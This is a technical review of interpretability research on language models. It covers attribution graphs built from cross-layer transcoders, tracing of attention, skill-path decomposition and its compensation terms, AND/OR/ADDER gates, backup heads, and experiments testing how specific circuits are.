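In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) go further and replace the MLPs altogether. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a path through it hard to interpret. They therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using a much larger set of units called features. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

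Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active on each token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three changes:

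- They freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model.
- They freeze the divisors in the normalisation layers.
- They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's.

The resulting local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match doesn't extend to other inputs, because the error terms are specific to one input.

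With these changes, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

effect of s on t = aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s, and wₛₜ is the sum over every route from s to t through attention heads and skip connections. A feature's input is the sum of the effects that reach it. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges between tokens, active features, errors and possible next tokens. Linearity holds only for direct effects, because each feature still has a threshold below which it stays off.

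The 18-layer model completes one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Each goes from features for the word to features that promote its initial in the right position, and then to "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a word, the features for its initial weakened.

For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku showed one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, which is good evidence that the paths are partly separate in the original model.

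### Error nodes and pruning

Each error term becomes an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A path traced backwards stops there, since nothing in the graph explains where the error came from. This can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. They could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

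Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the total influence of each node on every other. A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This removes about nine nodes in ten and all but about one edge in 500. Because the signs are gone, two paths that cancel each other can both count as influential.

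The same calculation shows how much of a graph the errors account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. For a prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, it was 0.61 before pruning, so 39% of the influence came from errors. Completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained, was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37 and completeness was 0.78.

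Cross-layer features also shorten the paths. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with separate transcoders contained a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model strengthens the signal layer by layer.

### Whether the graph matches the original model

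Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' influence scores with the effects of ablating features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between one feature's influence score on another and the effect of ablating the first on the second was 0.72. They froze the attention patterns during the ablations, so the test left out effects that work by changing where heads attend. They also note that the setup almost guarantees agreement for direct effects, so only indirect effects, which pass through other features, really test the scores.

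Results were less favourable in a broader comparison, where researchers made the same change inside the original model and the local replacement model and measured the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

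Features also make it hard to follow one skill across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A method that counts recurring paths, such as the skill-path method, would miss what these prompts share unless someone first grouped the related features by hand.

### Recovering the attention patterns

As in the expansion of simpler transformers, freezing attention hides how induction finds the word to copy. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not the role of the "Aunt" before it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain this and that theirs may be a step backwards here.

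Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem by expanding the attention score. The score is the product of a query and a key, each a sum over features, so it splits into one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that linked the final "Aunt" to "Sally" responded partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the heads most involved, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

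The expansion explains a head's score for each position but not the competition between positions in softmax. The number of possible chains of heads between two features also grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues put features on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one head at a time. But these features no longer replace the MLPs, so effects through an MLP are no longer linear. Explaining more of the attention therefore means losing some of the linearity that made the original graphs simple.

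The research group OpenMOSS has instead supplemented the transcoders with interpretable units for attention. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, users can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

### Developments in 2026

Other researchers have extended the original approach to new models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts images, with a separate transcoder for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs. Training takes a lot of compute, which Ameisen and colleagues estimated at about 210 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication by the company Goodfire, confirmed that the transcoders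 can find interesting structure in a known mechanism, but also found hints that the transcoders may break it down differently from the original model.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports better transcoders, which fix the total number of active features for each token but let the number in each layer vary. Over 100 prompts, they reached a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a design with a fixed number per layer. About 38% of the influence in the new graphs still starts at error nodes. These scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which come from a different model and different prompts.

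## Whether one path has an effect of its own in a nonlinear network

The skill-path method uses compensation terms to separate chains that an MLP would otherwise merge. Chen and colleagues say that, as a result, "ablating a specific path does not affect components outside that path". If so, each path has an effect of its own, whatever the other paths carry.

### Removing a term from the sum

Take an MLP with one neuron and a ReLU activation, which turns negative inputs into 0. The stream supplies x = −1 and a head supplies a = 2, so the neuron outputs ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1. It would output 0 given only the stream's input and 2 given only the head's. The compensation term is the difference between the actual output and the sum of these two, 1 − (0 + 2) = −1.

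A researcher who removes the head by deleting its term must then decide how to handle the compensation, which depended on the head.

| | Response to stream | Response to head | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Head removed, compensation fixed | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Head removed, compensation recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the head, the real neuron outputs ReLU(−1) = 0. Keeping the compensation fixed gives −1, which a ReLU cannot produce. Recomputing the compensation gives the correct output, but then removing the head also changes a second term, and the procedure amounts to cutting the edge from the head to the MLP as usual.

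With fixed compensation, removing the head always lowers the total by ReLU(a), whatever the stream carries. Chen and colleagues want this independence, but ReLU(a) is the head's effect on an MLP that receives only the head's output. If x were −10, the real neuron would output 0 with or without the head, but the decomposition would still give the head a term of 2 and cancel it with a compensation of −2. Frozen activations have a similar weakness.

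The main text of the skill-path paper doesn't specify whether the compensation terms change when pruning replaces an edge's value. The 2024 preprint assumes that compensation edges always exist, so pruning never deletes them, but their values could still change. The released code would show what Chen and colleagues did. Neither approach would support their claim, because keeping the terms fixed can give outputs the network would never produce, and recomputing them changes the rest of the sum.

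### Chains that meet in a later layer

The decomposition also works on only one layer at a time. The stream entering a layer is the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, but the method represents the MLP's response to that sum as a single term.

In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the term for the MLP's response to the incoming stream has 156 incoming edges, one from each of the 26 nodes in each of the six earlier layers. Suppose two of those nodes contribute −1 and 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and the others contribute nothing. The term is 1, and the formula doesn't determine how much of it comes from each node. Attention has the same problem, since a head computes its attention pattern from the whole stream. Giving each complete chain its own term would require splitting every component again by input node and adding new compensation terms wherever chains meet.

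The decomposition separates at most the routes within one layer, while a skill path usually crosses several layers. One can still measure a complete path by changing its message and holding the others at their normal values, as IPE does. In the ReLU example, the head's effect measured this way is 1 when x is −1, 2 when x is 0, and 0 when x is −10. Each number is correct for its input, but no single effect holds for all three inputs.

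### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The compensation term measures how inputs interact, which is often what a researcher wants to know. The same four researchers describe three kinds of interaction in a separate paper. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, define them by how a receiving component responds to its senders:

- **AND gate:** the receiver works only if all the senders are present.
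- **OR gate:** any one sender is enough.
- **ADDER gate:** each sender contributes separately, and the contributions add up.

Each gate is built in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. The heads output constants, and the activation function determines the kind of gate. Applying the skill-path decomposition to these gates gives the compensation terms below, along with the output after removing the first head.

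| Gate | Activation | Heads' outputs | Whole output | Separate responses | Compensation | Without first head, real | Without first head, compensation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(z − 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − z) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(z) | 1 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Holding the compensation term fixed gives the correct result only for the ADDER gate. After removing one head, the AND gate still works and the OR gate fails, the opposite of their real behavior. The AND gate's entire output is in the compensation term, which skill paths never go through, so each head's own term is 0 even though the gate needs both heads.

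### When an effect does not carry along a chain

Chen and colleagues also present path-level analysis as a way to avoid non-transitivity and preemption, the two problems with ablating single components that they take from Mueller.

Mueller illustrates non-transitivity with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

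Mueller's language-model example is numbered lists in Pythia 70M. Earlier researchers had found a circuit of interpretable features that predicts the next number. One important feature, in the attention output of layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming edges in their graph, so the graph did not show what activated it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the target instead of the model's answer. The new graph showed features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in any order in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2. The first search had left these features out because it kept only those that each had a large enough effect on the final answer.

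Mueller draws on conditions from the philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which, if one component affects a second and the second affects a third, the first also affects the third. One set of conditions requires every route from the first to the third to pass through the second. Mueller calls such a middle component a causal bottleneck and thinks few heads or neurons qualify, because a transformer has so many other routes. The entire residual stream could be a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much.

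Measuring a complete path avoids part of this problem, but Chen and colleagues only count paths whose edges have all survived pruning.

Suppose head u feeds head v, and v's output takes one route through w₁ that raises the answer's logit by 1 and another through w₂ that lowers it by 1. Working backwards from the output, ACDC tests the edges from v to w₁ and from v to w₂ separately and keeps both because each affects the logit. Then it tests the edge from u to v. If the signal on both routes comes from u, replacing it removes the +1 and the −1 together, so the logit stays the same and ACDC deletes the edge. This removes both chains from u before anyone counts them, even though changing one complete chain while holding the other fixed would change the logit by 1.

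One remedy is to keep edges that matter locally even if they hardly affect the answer. Mueller recommends keeping some of them but warns that including them all would make graphs unreadable. In the Pythia graph, the search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the particular texts used more than the general ability to continue a sequence. Mueller suggests finding circuits with varied data and testing them on separate data that differ in controlled ways.

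### Backup heads as a test

Mueller illustrates preemption with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but stopping Suzy wouldn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock would then hit it. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed the main name movers in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers took over. Mueller also cites the Hydra effect, in which later layers make up for a removed layer.

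Chen and colleagues did not detect the backup heads when they applied the skill-path method to IOI, and they took this as a sign that the method avoids preemption.

The skill-path method could fail to find backup name movers even if the model has them, because it prunes the model while the main name movers are working. The backups contribute little at that point, so ACDC is likely to delete their edges.

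Describing what the model does on an ordinary run, when the backups are mostly idle, is a reasonable aim for a skill path. But such a description has the same limit as UNPACK's credit scores and doesn't solve the problem Mueller raised.

The path-removal experiment doesn't help decide between the two readings, because Chen and colleagues removed the skill paths from the pruned circuit graph. If pruning had already removed the backup heads, those heads could not have taken over. Removing the same paths from the complete model might have had a much smaller effect.

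### What ACDC does to interchangeable edges

Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect backups to be missing. They distinguish noising from denoising. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces some components' values with those from a run on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores normal values. ACDC and most other circuit methods use noising.

Suppose A₁ and A₂ feed an OR gate. If ACDC replaces A₁ first, the output doesn't change because A₂ is still there, so ACDC permanently deletes A₁'s edge. Replacing A₂ then changes the gate's output, so ACDC keeps that edge. Testing the edges in the opposite order would have left only A₁. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two, depending on the initial values of its masks. EAP keeps neither, because it estimates the effect of each edge with the other in place.

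Unlike noising, denoising finds both edges into an OR gate, because restoring either one turns the gate on. But it misses the edges into an AND gate, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still missing. Chen and colleagues therefore score each edge by the sum of its noising and denoising effects. They tested this on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges.

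Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising, as expected if the combined search had found more of the alternatives. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For each method, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, pairs found by noising disagreed on more edges than pairs found by the combined search, by an average of 21.8 edges for ACDC, 89.6 for Edge Pruning and 4.7 for EAP.

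With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful to the model's output as the noising circuits, because one edge of an OR gate is enough to activate it when the circuit runs alone.

The gates were also consistent with the known IOI circuit. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The three main name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output, and ADDER gates overall contributed more to the output than the other two kinds. This fits Mueller's view that parallel causes usually have additive effects, but the OR gates are evidence that redundant causes also exist, at least in GPT-2 small.

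The method for labelling gates has a flaw. Chen and colleagues call an edge OR if denoising finds it and noising does not, and ADDER if both find it. But they report that ACDC's noising search keeps one edge of an OR gate. Denoising finds both edges, so the method labels the kept edge ADDER and the other one OR. It mislabels AND gates in the same way, with noising and denoising swapped. Chen and colleagues discuss the errors that arise when the two circuits differ in size, but making the sizes equal doesn't correct this one. The proportions of the three gates are therefore less reliable than the evidence that noising misses redundant edges.

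The 2025 analysis implies that the ACDC graphs from which skill paths come already lack some redundant edges. Filtering paths by how often they appear across many graphs could even remove both of two interchangeable edges. If each edge survived in half the graphs, every path through either one would score at most 0.5, below the recommended threshold of 0.6 to 0.7. The skill graph would then contain neither edge, although the model always uses at least one of them.

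### Why denoising may not find a backup

An OR gate resembles a backup arrangement, since either sender is enough, but its two senders are active at the same time. A backup starts working only when the main head stops. A small network shows why the difference matters. Let the signal s be 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let

main head: m = s

backup head: b = ReLU(s − m)

output: y = m + b

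On the normal prompt, m is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. On the corrupted prompt, all three are 0. The table shows the output before and after each test of what the heads send to the output.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: replace the main head's contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Noising: replace the backup's contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising: restore the main head's contribution | 0 | 1 |
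| Denoising: restore the backup's contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the main head everywhere, then replace the backup's contribution | 1 | 0 |

Denoising misses the backup because the value it restores comes from a normal run, in which the backup was idle. Restoring the signal that enters the backup would work, because b would then be ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. But a search that runs backwards from the output, as ACDC does, would already have discarded the backup's outgoing edge, so it would find no effect. Backup name movers appear in Chen and colleagues' OR graph for IOI, however, perhaps because real backups are mostly but not completely idle.

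Besides denoising, Mueller recommends forcing inactive components to high values, which would reveal this backup. He also suggests ablating the components a search has already found and looking for others that then start to matter.

Testing every combination of components isn't practical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Sets of three can matter, since the IOI backups became important when Wang and colleagues removed three heads together. Starting from the heads already known to matter makes the search much smaller, but this works better for backups than for simultaneous causes, which may not include any of those heads.

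### An experiment that could decide

The IOI circuit is a good place to test the competing readings because its name movers and their backups are already known. An experiment could have three stages:

1. Extract the name-mover skill paths from the intact model in the usual way.
2. Remove those paths from the complete model, let every other component respond, and compare the output with what the decomposition predicts, first with compensation fixed and then with it recomputed.
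3. Disable the three main name movers, repeat the extraction, and check whether paths through the backup heads now appear.

The second stage needs two versions. The first would cut only the name movers' routes to the output, which leaves the backups idle and measures how much the main paths contribute on an ordinary run. The second would remove the name movers' output everywhere, so that the backups could take over. The difference between the two results would show how much of the skill the original paths did not include.

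If the model still answers "Mary" in the second version, and new paths through the backups appear in the third stage, the method missed the backups because the main heads masked them. Wang and colleagues' result makes this outcome likely. If the extraction finds no new paths even though the backups now produce the answer, the pruning or the frequency count is at fault. Chen and colleagues' reading would hold only if the first extraction predicted how the model behaves after the main heads are removed.

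Toy models would be an easier first test, because their correct circuits are known in advance. Mueller proposes building some with redundant causes, preemption and non-transitive effects, and the 2025 paper already provides working AND, OR and ADDER gates. Running the full skill-path procedure on them would show which interactions it recovers, before anyone tries to interpret the several hundred paths it finds in GPT-2.

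## Whether the extracted paths belong to one skill

A path can affect the output and still serve many skills. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the paths that remained after subtraction and looked at what the model could still do, to check whether those paths served only the skill under study.

### Removing a skill's paths

Chen and colleagues drew 500 random samples for each skill, counting the four in-context learning datasets separately. They deleted different sets of paths from the circuit graphs and measured how often the model still gave its original answer. Accuracy before any deletion is 1.00, since the original answer counts as correct.

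| Samples | After deleting 50 random paths | 500 random paths | The skill's own paths | Another skill's paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Induction | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| In-context learning: film reviews | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| In-context learning: counting | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| In-context learning: facts | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
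| In-context learning: colours | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

Deleting a skill's own paths did much more damage than deleting 500 random paths, which is roughly the number in each skill graph. This is good evidence that the extracted paths matter to the output.

Deleting the paths extracted for a skill harmed the model's performance on that skill, but deleting another skill's paths was just as harmful, so the harm is not evidence that the extracted paths belong to one skill. For example, the previous-token samples are two-token texts such as "that most", with no worked examples, yet the model got none of them right after losing its in-context learning paths for film reviews.

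Li and Subramani measure this with a specificity gap, which is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing other tasks' circuits. Their formula gives an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for the table above. The true difference could be larger, because nearly every deletion reduced accuracy to zero and it can't fall further. Deleting only 50 of a skill's paths would leave room for a difference to appear.

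Accuracy this low is suspicious. A model that has lost only induction should still predict from the last token and the topic, and sometimes match its original answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that many previous-token samples don't need the skill, because "China" alone may be enough to suggest "mainland" after "In China". The model should still give its original answer on such samples after the previous-token paths are deleted, but it did so on only 1% of all the samples. Either the deletion damaged more than the skill, or the 500 samples included almost none that don't need it.

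Chen and colleagues also plotted the outputs with t-SNE, which arranges complicated data on a flat map. After the deletions, the outputs moved away from the originals and towards those for the background and self texts, as they should if only the skill is gone. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the map can't show how close the match is. It would be more informative to count how often the damaged model gives the same answer as it does on the background text.

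### Paths that several skills share

In the preprint's appendix, Chen and colleagues respond to the cross-skill problem by repeating the experiment, this time deleting only another skill's paths that were not in the samples' own skill graph. Accuracy stayed at 0.81 or higher. For previous-token samples, accuracy was 0.88 after deleting the paths found only in the induction graph, compared with 0.42 after deleting 100 random edges.

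Some of the numbers must be wrong. Testing a skill against its own samples compares its graph with itself, so it should delete no paths and give 1.00, but three of the six entries are between 0.91 and 0.96. Chen and colleagues also report deleting 129 paths in the induction example, but the induction graph has 466 paths and the previous-token graph has 325, so at least 141 induction paths must lie outside the previous-token graph. A few errors of this size wouldn't change the overall pattern.

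The reply shows that most of the damage came from paths the skill graphs share. Chen and colleagues expected this, since they think complex skills contain simpler ones. But the shared paths could also be ones the model needs for almost any prediction, such as the early steps that turn a token's embedding into something later layers can use. Either explanation would account for both sets of results.

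A more informative test would delete only the paths that induction does not share with other skills, then measure accuracy on induction samples. If accuracy collapsed, those paths would be doing something specific to induction. If it stayed high, they would contribute little, even though they distinguish induction's graph from those of other skills.

Li and Subramani ran this kind of test on ordinary circuits of heads and MLPs. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components that both circuits use from those that only one uses. For five of their six tasks, removing the components exclusive to a task harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

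The skill-path method can also restore shared edges after subtracting them. In the preprint, an in-context learning path must score above 0.8 to be kept, and a path found in more than half of the background graphs can't score above 0.5. Even so, between 14% and 29% of these frequent background paths appear in the skill graph for the same dataset. Chen and colleagues explain that the discarded paths return as parts of longer ones.

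This is legitimate if the longer chain is specific to the skill, but it undermines the removal experiment. Deleting the chain by cutting its edges also removes the common edge inside it, which may disable many other abilities. A fairer test would change only the message sent along the complete chain, as IPE does.

The preprint lists about 90 paths for the simplest skill, previous-token, and all but four are single edges rather than chains.

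### Whether random paths are a fair control

The random deletions rule out the explanation that removing any 500 paths would ruin the model. Deleting even 1,000 of the 6,875 edges under consideration at random left accuracy above 0.1. But the random paths match the skill paths only in number.

Many skill paths also end at the same few components, so deleting them all can cut a component off from most of its inputs. Five hundred random deletions affect about 7% of the edges and are spread over many components. Part of the difference may therefore come from where the deletions fall.

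A better control would use paths that are just as frequent and arrive at the same layers, but are also common on the background text. If deleting those did as much damage, the experiment would be detecting general importance. Li and Subramani partly do this by matching their random sets to each circuit in size and in the mix of heads and MLPs. The mix matters a great deal because in Llama 3.2 3B, MLPs make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit.

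The comparison of 0.88 with 0.42 in the preprint's reply has a different flaw. Random deletions come from the sample's own circuit graph, so each removes something that was there, but some of another skill's paths may already be missing from that graph, so deleting them would change nothing.

Chen and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't involve deletion. They looked at texts where the model fails to continue a repeated pattern. The largest change was at the fifth head of layer 2 followed by that layer's MLP, which received 37% fewer paths than when the model succeeded. This is a cleaner comparison than deletion because the trigger for induction is present in both groups. However, pruning preserves whatever answer the model gives, and the graphs for two different answers would probably differ somewhat anyway.

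### Changing the background text

If the subtraction works, reasonable changes to the background text shouldn't affect the result much. Chen and colleagues tried four versions for induction. For "Chinese lesson 1.2: Chinese", they were:

| Change | Background text |
|---|---|
| Replace the last token with the model's own continuation | Chinese lesson 1.2: The |
| Delete the last token | Chinese lesson 1.2: |
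| Delete the earlier occurrence | lesson 1.2: Chinese |
| Replace the token after the earlier occurrence | Chinese people 1.2: Chinese |

The difference between two graphs is the number of edges found in only one of them, divided by the total number of edges in both. It ranges from 0% for identical graphs to 100% for graphs with no edges in common. The background graphs differed by 6.4% to 12.9%, but the final skill graphs by only 3.5% to 5.8%.

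The last version still has the form "A B ... A", so the model can use induction to continue it with "people". Pruning should keep the induction paths for this text too, and the subtraction should remove them from the skill graph. But the resulting skill graph differed from the other three by less than 5%.

Chen and colleagues used "people" because the model predicts it after "Chinese", so a possible benign explanation is that the model does not need induction to produce it. The other possibility is that the background text has little influence on which paths survive. Building a skill graph without background subtraction would show which is right.

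Chen and colleagues also checked which skills the frequent background and self paths belong to, counting a path as frequent if it appeared in more than half of the graphs. They say about 10% to 20% matched none of the skills they studied, although their table gives 11% to 24%. They attribute these paths to other abilities needed to process the texts. This supports their claim that ordinary circuit graphs contain extraneous effects, but it doesn't show that the subtraction removes all of them.

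The texts for the other two skills have obvious gaps. In a two-token sample, the previous token is also the first token of the text. Many attention heads attend to the first token by default, and neither one-token altered text would reveal this. A path through such a head could therefore be mistaken for part of the previous-token skill. For in-context learning, the background text drops the worked examples, so anything the model does because a text is longer or has a repetitive layout would count as in-context learning. A background text that kept the examples but scrambled their answers would be a closer match.

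### Discarding samples that score low

Chen and colleagues had to drop some of the data before they could extract paths for the two simpler skills. Before they did, no previous-token path scored above 0.54 and no induction path above 0.61, while the best in-context learning path reached 0.98. The preprint's default thresholds are 0.6 for the previous-token skill and 0.7 for induction, so both skill graphs would have been empty.

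The researchers suspected that many samples gave the expected answer without using the skill. To find them, they divided the samples into two clusters using the top-scoring tenth of the paths. These paths scored high in one cluster and close to zero in the other. They kept the high-scoring cluster and tried to split it again. The previous-token samples stopped separating after two rounds and the induction samples after one, while the in-context learning samples never separated. The strongest previous-token path listed in the preprint scores 0.89.

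This is a circular way to raise a score. Ten paths unrelated to any skill, each appearing in a random half of the samples, would have an average frequency of 0.50. Keeping only the samples that contain at least six of them would raise the average to 0.66, and requiring at least seven would raise it to 0.74, enough to pass either threshold.

Chance alone would not produce a cluster close to zero, so the real data contain two kinds of sample. The difference between them is less clear. The high-scoring previous-token samples include "Adriano", "iPhone", "Windows" and "stressful", while the low-scoring ones include "In Singapore", "than they" and "The country". Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the previous token only when the two tokens are closely related in meaning.

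But most of the high-scoring examples are single words that the tokenizer splits into two tokens. The paths may therefore rejoin split words, a narrower skill than receiving information from the previous token. A few examples, such as "Could you" and "If the", don't fit this explanation.

Clustering can also change what counts as a skill. On the IOI task, Chen and colleagues found another distinct cluster among the induction samples and used it to define a separate skill, detecting duplicate tokens. They may well be right to separate the two skills, but the boundary between them then depends on the clustering as well as on the altered texts.

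A safer method would choose samples without looking at their paths. For example, it could keep only samples where the model's answer changes when it sees the last token alone. This would directly exclude cases like "In China", and a high path score on the remaining samples would be stronger evidence.

### How specific other circuits are

Three studies from 2026 tested specificity in larger models. None of them used skill paths, but they show what a convincing test requires.

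Li and Subramani's approach is the closest to a skill graph because it also counts recurrence. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They used 200 other examples to measure the effect of removing the circuit.

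They repeated all this with individual MLP neurons as the units. The table gives results for two ways of scoring the units, EAP-IG and RelP. Reuse is the share of one example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

| Unit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
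| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Heads and MLPs recur across examples but are used in every task, while neurons are much more specific to a task but rarely recur. Replacing values with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. In a limited test on Gemma 2 2B, interpretable features behaved much like neurons.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the start of the text. Such general-purpose components could account for the cross-skill damage in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which also used heads and MLPs as its units. A chain of these components could be more specific to one skill than any component alone, but that still needs testing.

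Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found much clearer separation. They used EAP-IG to extract circuits for ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, with 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. They then kept one task's circuit, patched every other edge, and measured how well the model could do a different task. The table shows faithfulness in Qwen3 8B for circuits with 2.5% of the edges.

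| Circuit taken from | Arithmetic | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out an expression | Subject–verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

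The arithmetic circuit works almost as well when the sum is in words, so it doesn't depend on seeing digits. It is useless for the two language tasks. The separation is weaker in the other direction, since the agreement circuit scores 40% as high as the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap between circuits doesn't prove independence, because a few shared edges may account for much of the circuits' performance.

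These results are compatible with Li and Subramani's. If two tasks share some components but each also needs others of its own, removing either task's circuit ruins both tasks because it removes the shared components. Keeping only one circuit, however, supports only the task it came from. Removal experiments will therefore tend to make circuits look less specific than experiments that keep only the circuit.

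A skill graph alone can't reproduce an answer, so Chen and colleagues couldn't use Kisako and colleagues' test unchanged. They could adapt it by running an induction prompt through the background graph and then adding the induction paths. The answer should change to the repeated token, and adding the same number of paths from another skill should not have that effect.

The size of a circuit also affects how specific it looks. When Kisako and colleagues replaced fixed-size circuits with the smallest circuit that passed a set level of faithfulness on its own task, the spelling-out circuits became less useful for other tasks. They think the fixed-size circuits had included edges that spelling out doesn't need.

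Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, deliberately varied the size limit. They looked for the components behind code models' preference for writing in Python, testing 55 settings drawn from ten models, three alternative languages (Rust, C# and PHP), two sets of prompts and two size limits. In each setting, they ranked components by the effect of removing them, kept the top 12 or the top 40, and searched those for a small circuit. They then patched the circuit's activity from a prompt in the other language into a Python prompt, and compared the effect with that of patching 30 random component sets of the same size.

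With a limit of 12 components, one of 15 circuits in the base models beat the random sets after correction for multiple tests. With a limit of 40, six did. Only CodeLlama 7B with Rust passed at both limits. The choice of prompts mattered more than the limit. The measured preference was about 1.6 on prompts built to force a choice of language but only about 0.01 on ordinary code, where no circuit passed.

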